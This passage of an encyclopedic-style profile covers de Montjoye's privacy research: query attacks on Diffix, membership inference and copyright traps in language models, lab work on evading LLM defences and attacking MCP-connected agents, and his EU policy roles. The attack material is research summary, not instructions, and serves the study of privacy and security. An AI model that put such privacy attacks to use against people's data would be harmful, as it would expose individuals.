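QuerySnout was also slow, because it had to keep improving 100 sets of queries for each target. *QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) improved a single set in small steps. Each step was 450 times faster and the search needed 25 times as many of them, so it ran 18 times faster overall. This made it feasible to test many more people, some of whom are much easier to attack than others, and to search a richer query language. That language allows about 10^752 possible attacks, compared with 10^131 in QuerySnout's. QueryCheetah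 found attacks in parts of Diffix's language that nobody had exploited, and ways around defences its makers had added after earlier attacks. The paper won a distinguished paper award at the ACM's 2024 computer security conference.

### Membership inference on language models

A trained model, like a published statistic, is derived from many people's data and may reveal something about each of them. The standard check is a membership inference attack, which tests whether a particular record or document was in the data. Researchers first used such attacks in 2008 against published aggregates and later against machine-learning models.

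With a language model, the attack relies on memorisation. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a passage is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. A passage the model has memorised gets a lower loss. But a low loss can also mean that the passage is predictable, so a good attack has to distinguish memorised passages from predictable ones.

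In *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, Meeus, Jain, Marek Rei and de Montjoye tried this on whole books. They reached an AUC of 0.86 on OpenLLaMA, an openly available language model. The AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random document from the training data above a random one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch rivals who copied them. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to text in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. An author inserts a unique, made-up sequence many times into a document, then later checks whether a model assigns that sequence a higher probability than it would if it had not been trained on the document.

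They tested this while their partners were training CroissantLLM, a French and English model with 1.3 billion parameters, on three trillion tokens. The researchers put traps in 7,500 public-domain books and added the books to the training data. The traps were 25, 50 or 100 tokens long. Another model, LLaMA-2 7B, generated most of them, and the researchers inserted each of these synthetic traps 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times at random places in one book. They made a second batch in the same way and kept it out of the training data for comparison. Since only chance decided which sequences went in, any difference in the model's loss between the two batches had to come from training.

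The test that worked best on long traps divides CroissantLLM's loss on a sequence by LLaMA-2's loss on it, which corrects for text that any model would find easy. It gave these AUCs:

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

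Most of the results in the table are close to guessing. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had suggested that repetition readily leads to memorisation. They wondered whether the model was failing to memorise the traps because they were gibberish, so they also repeated genuine 50-token excerpts from the books 100 times. The AUC was 0.492, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Among the longest and most repeated traps, less predictable text was easier to detect, with the AUC rising from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least.

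The best result required adding 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap to each book, which roughly doubled the length of the average book in the experiment, from 98,000 tokens to 198,000. Meeus and colleagues accepted that this may not suit book authors, but they thought it feasible for online publishers, who can hide text from readers while leaving it visible to the programs that collect web pages. They confirmed that one such program picked up a hidden trap. An AUC of 0.748 is too low to prove much about a single document, but a publisher with thousands of trapped articles could combine the evidence from all of them.

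A developer could also defeat the traps by removing repeated passages from the training data. To try to get round this, Meeus, Shilov and de Montjoye studied near-duplicates, copies of a trap with some of the tokens changed. They found that altered copies also add to a model's memory of a passage, and a search for exact repeats would miss them. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), they acknowledge that a determined developer who targets the traps could still remove them. The finding also matters for privacy, because deleting exact duplicates of someone's personal details may not stop a model from memorising them. Shilov and Meeus presented this line of work at the ICML conference in July 2025 and discussed its implications for benchmarks, since a model may have trained on slightly altered versions of the test questions.

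### Checking the tests themselves

The trap experiment also raised doubts about earlier results. Before inserting any traps, Meeus and colleagues tested two existing methods on CroissantLLM, using 500 unaltered books from the training data and 500 they had randomly left out. The lab's own method scored 0.51, down from 0.86 in earlier tests, and a rival method scored 0.52, down from 0.88. The researchers attributed the drops to the model, which was small for the amount of text it was trained on and so memorised little.

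The random split may also be part of the explanation. In most earlier studies, researchers had to collect the two groups of documents after the model was trained, often by taking the outside group from texts published later. Older and newer texts differ in vocabulary and subject, so a classifier can separate them without learning anything about the model. Meeus, Shilov, Jain and colleagues argued this in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)*, which won the best paper award at the SaTML conference in 2025. Their argument casts doubt on many published results, including the lab's own 0.86, and their preferred remedy is random assignment of the kind used in the trap experiment.

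The computation required is another obstacle to testing models. The usual way to find the most exposed records is to train many extra copies of a model, some with a given record and some without, and compare them. This is impractical for a large model. At the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, Shilov presented a method that needs less computation, which he had developed with Joseph Pollock, Euodia Dodd and de Montjoye. It uses loss traces, which record how a model's loss on each training example changes during training. A developer can save these during an ordinary training run and, without carrying out an attack, use unusual traces to find examples that an attacker could probably detect.

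### A new name

By then a large part of the group's work concerned AI models. In November 2025 the group renamed itself the AI Security and Privacy Lab, saying that the new name "better reflects the direction and focus of our research" and that its mission had not changed.

The lab now has a research fellow and nine PhD students. Some still work on census tables and query-based systems, and others on synthetic data, which companies often share in the belief that artificial records can't expose real people. The lab also tests how well image-scanning systems and the defences of language models resist deliberate evasion. Outside privacy, de Montjoye has worked with Rocher and Arnaud Tournier on whether pricing algorithms can collude.

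Agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, are a major focus of the AI Security and Privacy Lab's current research. The lab singles out the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside data and tools, as a source of new kinds of attack and misuse. An assistant that can read someone's files and also send messages has more ways to leak them than a model that only answers questions. The PhD students working on agent security include Peter Romov, who spent more than a decade building machine-learning systems at companies such as Meta and Yandex.

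## Public roles: phone data for development, competition policy and data protection

De Montjoye's public work began with the question from his thesis of how to use phone records for good without exposing the people in them. At the height of the Ebola crisis in 2014, qualified researchers could not get the records they needed in time, although phone companies and UN agencies tried to help. Privacy was one of the main concerns. De Montjoye, Pentland, Blondel and 18 others described the episode in a December 2018 paper on the conscientious use of phone data. The group included people from Orange, Telenor, UNICEF and the Flowminder Foundation, a non-profit that analyses phone data for aid work.

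### Four ways to share phone records

The paper argued that phone data lacked agreed arrangements like those that already existed for census and tax data. It proposed four models, all for projects that need only statistics as their final output, such as tracing where people go after a disaster. None of the models covers targeted advertising or lending decisions, which need information about individuals.

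| Model | What outsiders receive | What it guards against | Main threat left | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | Altered copy of individual records, under contract | Easy re-identification, and long exposure if it happens | Re-identification from known places and times | Small or medium groups, moderately trusted |
| Pre-computed indicators and synthetic data | Published statistics or artificial records | Matching the release to individuals | Harm to a whole group | Anyone |
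| Remote access | Aggregate results from work done on the operator's servers | Mass re-identification and copying of the data | Re-identification of one targeted person | Highly trusted analysts |
| Question-and-answer | Aggregate answers to coded questions | The same, and analysts browsing individual records | A break-in at the server | Medium to large numbers of users |

The Data for Development challenges were limited releases. Once researchers hold a copy, the operator can't stop someone from stealing it or putting it online. The operator can also usually alter the data only once, so it has to decide how before anyone knows all the ways people will want to use the data.

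Indicators, such as a count of phones near each antenna, are safer to publish than individual call records because they are much harder to match with what someone remembers about a particular person. Flowminder released indicators of this kind, as maps of population flows, during the fight against Ebola. Counts can still harm people without identifying them, for example if they reveal how members of a religious minority behave and this leads to discrimination.

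With remote access, the operator can leave the records nearly unaltered, because they stay on its premises and it can monitor what analysts do with them. A few registered researchers worked this way after the Nepal earthquake. The drawback is that the operator must pay for a secure system and the staff to run it.

In the question-and-answer model, a user might ask how many people travelled from one city to another between two dates and get back 3,159. The system can check the code behind the question, refuse to answer unless enough people contributed, add noise and log every request. De Montjoye and colleagues judged that, with all these protections in place, the risk of someone inferring a person's secrets from the answers was moderate. The protections matter because Diffix let analysts write almost any condition into a query, whereas a system that runs only approved programs need not allow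 the pair of queries that exposed Bob.

### OPAL

OPAL, short for "Open Algorithms", was an attempt to put the question-and-answer model into practice. It grew out of conversations in 2015 at the launch of the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that promotes the use of data for development. Its founders were Imperial, the MIT Media Lab, Orange, the World Economic Forum and Data-Pop Alliance, a non-profit working on data and development. De Montjoye took part through Imperial, which helped develop the software.

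The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *OPAL Case Study* describes how certified algorithms run behind the phone company's firewall on simply anonymised records, and selected users receive only aggregates such as population density. A local council in each country oversees the project's ethics and checks that the uses fit local needs. A $250,000 grant from the Partnership and the World Bank paid for the first steps, and France's development agency, AFD, then contributed €1.5 million.

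OPAL pilots began in mid-2017 with Sonatel in Senegal and Telefónica in Colombia, alongside both countries' statistical offices. By the end of 2018 the partners had installed servers in both countries, secured approval from the data-protection authorities and built demonstration versions with three algorithms. The prototype worked from end to end on real Senegalese data and was undergoing security tests. The Partnership, one of OPAL's funders, did not yet count it among the projects that had influenced decisions.

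One of its first users, the research group IPAR in Senegal, wanted to map weekly markets. Another, the peace foundation FIP in Colombia, hoped to estimate displacement by the armed conflict, see where small-scale drug dealing had moved after a crackdown, and find out which prisons were linked to extortion by phone. The last two uses show why the 2018 paper raised concerns about groups, since an aggregate that marks a neighbourhood as a likely drug market affects everyone who lives there.

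OPAL's planners sought at least $2 million more and hoped to reach up to ten countries by 2025. In early 2020 the founders asked Flowminder to lead the work with phone companies. That work began in Haiti with the operator Digicel, with money from AFD and the Hewlett Foundation. According to Flowminder, the programme relies on FlowKit, its own software, which Digicel Haiti and operators in Ghana, Congo and Namibia already used.

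Flowminder's *OPAL programme* describes a web platform that offers coarse mobility figures for free and finer ones for a fee. Users choose from ready-made indicators, so to them it looks more like the second of the four models than the fourth, although the computation still happens behind the operator's firewall. OPAL's founders make up the advisory board, where de Montjoye represents Imperial College London, but Flowminder makes the decisions. In an endorsement on its website, he says OPAL will let people "fully use data for good while protecting the privacy of individuals". This is a bolder claim than in the 2018 paper, where he and his co-authors insisted that none of the models was a silver bullet.

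OPAL for Humanitarian Action, a separate offshoot in Senegal, uses Sonatel's data to study migration caused by climate change. Data-Pop Alliance reports that in 2023 the World Food Programme picked it from 379 applications for an accelerator, as one of four "early-stage" projects. The first pilot in Senegal had begun six years earlier.

### Adviser to Margrethe Vestager

On 28 March 2018 Margrethe Vestager, the EU's Competition Commissioner, appointed de Montjoye as a special adviser along with the law professor Heike Schweitzer and the economist Jacques Crémer. Skadden's *Competition Policy for the Digital Era* (2019) gives the end of their mandate as 31 March 2019. The post was part-time, and special advisers work about 25 days a year on average, according to the European Commission's *Role of special advisers*.

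Vestager asked the three how competition policy should change to keep promoting innovation in the digital age. Their report of about 130 pages, *Competition policy for the digital era*, came out on 4 April 2019. It starts from three features of digital markets that together make a large incumbent very hard to dislodge. Serving one more user costs very little, a network is worth more to each user when others are on it, and data feeds back into the service. The advisers saw a need to change how authorities enforce competition law, but not its goals.

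Their proposals on data follow from this. A user who can't take her data with her is less likely to leave a platform. They therefore thought that steps by a dominant platform to stop people from switching, or from using several platforms at once, "should be suspect under competition law". The GDPR's right to data portability lets her ask for a copy of her data and take it to a rival, but the copy starts to go out of date as soon as she gets it. Data interoperability goes further by letting the rival keep reading her data, with her permission, while she continues to use the first platform.

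In *Don't break up digital giants, force them to give users data access*, an article for Imperial's news service, Rutland reports that the advisers offered interoperability as a possible alternative to breaking companies up, which Elizabeth Warren was then proposing in her US presidential campaign. They were more cautious about making an incumbent share its large datasets with competitors. An AI start-up might need them, but an authority would first have to show that the data was indispensable and weigh both sides' interests. The advisers also wanted to stop dominant platforms from favouring their own products and to give independent researchers access to enough data to study platforms.

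Lawyers argued most about the burden of proof. For some takeovers of potential rivals, the advisers wanted the companies to show that the deal did no harm, or that its benefits outweighed the harm. In Chilling Competition's *The report on ‘Competition policy for the digital era’ is out* (2019), a former doctoral student of Schweitzer's praised the report as very readable but asked why the law should change without evidence that it was failing. The blogger added that the Commission could not make such changes on its own. In *European Commission publishes report on competition policy for the digital era*, the law firm CMS found interesting ideas on data but too little clear guidance for companies. A blog run by the technology industry's trade association CCIA said the report "misses the mark".

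Several of the ideas are now law. The Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, bars the largest platforms from favouring their own services in rankings and requires them to let users move their data continuously and in real time. Since March 2024, Google has also had to open features of Android to other companies' products and share anonymised search data with rival search engines, according to the European Commission (2026).

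It is harder to say how much of this came from the three advisers. A British panel under the economist Jason Furman had published a report on digital competition a month before theirs. The Act also departs from the advisers' method by imposing the same duties on every designated platform in advance, whereas they held that an authority must always analyse the individual case.

### The data-protection posts

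The Belgian Parliament appointed de Montjoye as an expert to the country's Data Protection Authority, probably before he took up his post with Didier Reynders. The PETRAS biography, written after his year with Vestager, mentions the Belgian appointment but not the Reynders post. He most likely sat on the authority's knowledge centre, which gives opinions on draft laws and whose members Parliament appoints. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Benoeming van een Franstalig lid van het kenniscentrum van de Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2023) gave 3 April 2025 as the end of the term for one of the centre's six seats, which had fallen vacant that year. If his seat followed the same calendar, his term also ended by then.

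Reynders, the EU's Justice Commissioner from December 2019 to late 2024, made him special adviser on AI and data protection. De Montjoye's biographies mention the competition report from his year with Vestager, but they give no dates for the Reynders post and mention no comparable work from it. The post had ended by about mid-2024, since the Commission's list of serving advisers from that time includes none for Reynders.

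Both posts have ended, but some old biographies still list them as current, including *de Montjoye*, a speaker page for the privacy conference CPDP.

### Chief Technology Officer

De Montjoye now holds a senior management post in the European Commission's competition department, where he could only recommend changes as Vestager's adviser. The Commission advertised the job, Chief Technology Officer on a temporary contract, in May 2025. It announced his appointment on 16 October, before settling his start date, according to MLex's *Former commission adviser to head up EU antitrust watchdog's technology office* (2025). The department's organisation chart from the European Commission (2026) shows him in the post on 1 September 2026, with a unit for data analysis and technology under his office.

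The job brought him close to a dispute like the one over his card study. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must share its search data, including with AI chatbots that offer search. The data has to be anonymised first, and commentators disagreed over whether the Commission's proposed measures would do that. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* repeats in its title the objection that Barth-Jones and El Emam had raised in 2015. ICLE, a law-and-economics think tank, quoted the 2019 competition report in its comments as a warning from supporters of data sharing against taking it too far.

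The Commission adopted its final decision on 16 July 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* says the Commission had considerably strengthened the privacy safeguards since its April draft, and lists a segregated processing environment among them. That environment resembles the remote-access model of 2018. But the organisation chart puts digital platforms under a different directorate, and the public record does not show whether de Montjoye played any part in the decision.

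### Citations and a change in the law

Courts and public bodies have also cited his research. The AI Security and Privacy Lab lists three prominent cases, including a motion to dismiss in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* that mentioned *Unique in the Crowd*. The lawsuit challenged the city's collection of location data from rented scooters. The court dismissed it, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022.

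The lab says the European Data Protection Board's December 2024 opinion on AI models cites a paper by Creţu, Florent Guépin and de Montjoye on whether a trained model reveals how the variables in its training data are correlated. In the opinion, the Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, tells those authorities not to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. This affects how they apply the GDPR but does not change the text of the law.

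According to the lab, the International AI Safety Report 2025 cites the lab's work on finding the people most exposed by a synthetic dataset. The report summarises research for governments and does not recommend particular policies.

In Britain, de Montjoye helped to change a proposed law. The Data Protection Bill of 2017 would have made it a crime to re-identify people in anonymised data, which would have outlawed much of his group's research. That November he presented his work to Karen Bradley, the minister responsible for the bill, and talked to officials and members of the House of Lords. *Europe’s competition chief appoints Imperial academic as top adviser*, an article by Rutland for de Montjoye's employer, says the government then agreed to an amendment reflecting his concerns. Rutland's article of the following year says only that his expertise "helped". The Data Protection Act 2018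 gives a defence to researchers who re-identify people to test how well data is anonymised. They must reasonably believe that the test is in the public interest, intend no harm, and report what they did to the regulator or the organisation responsible for the data, within 72 hours where feasible.
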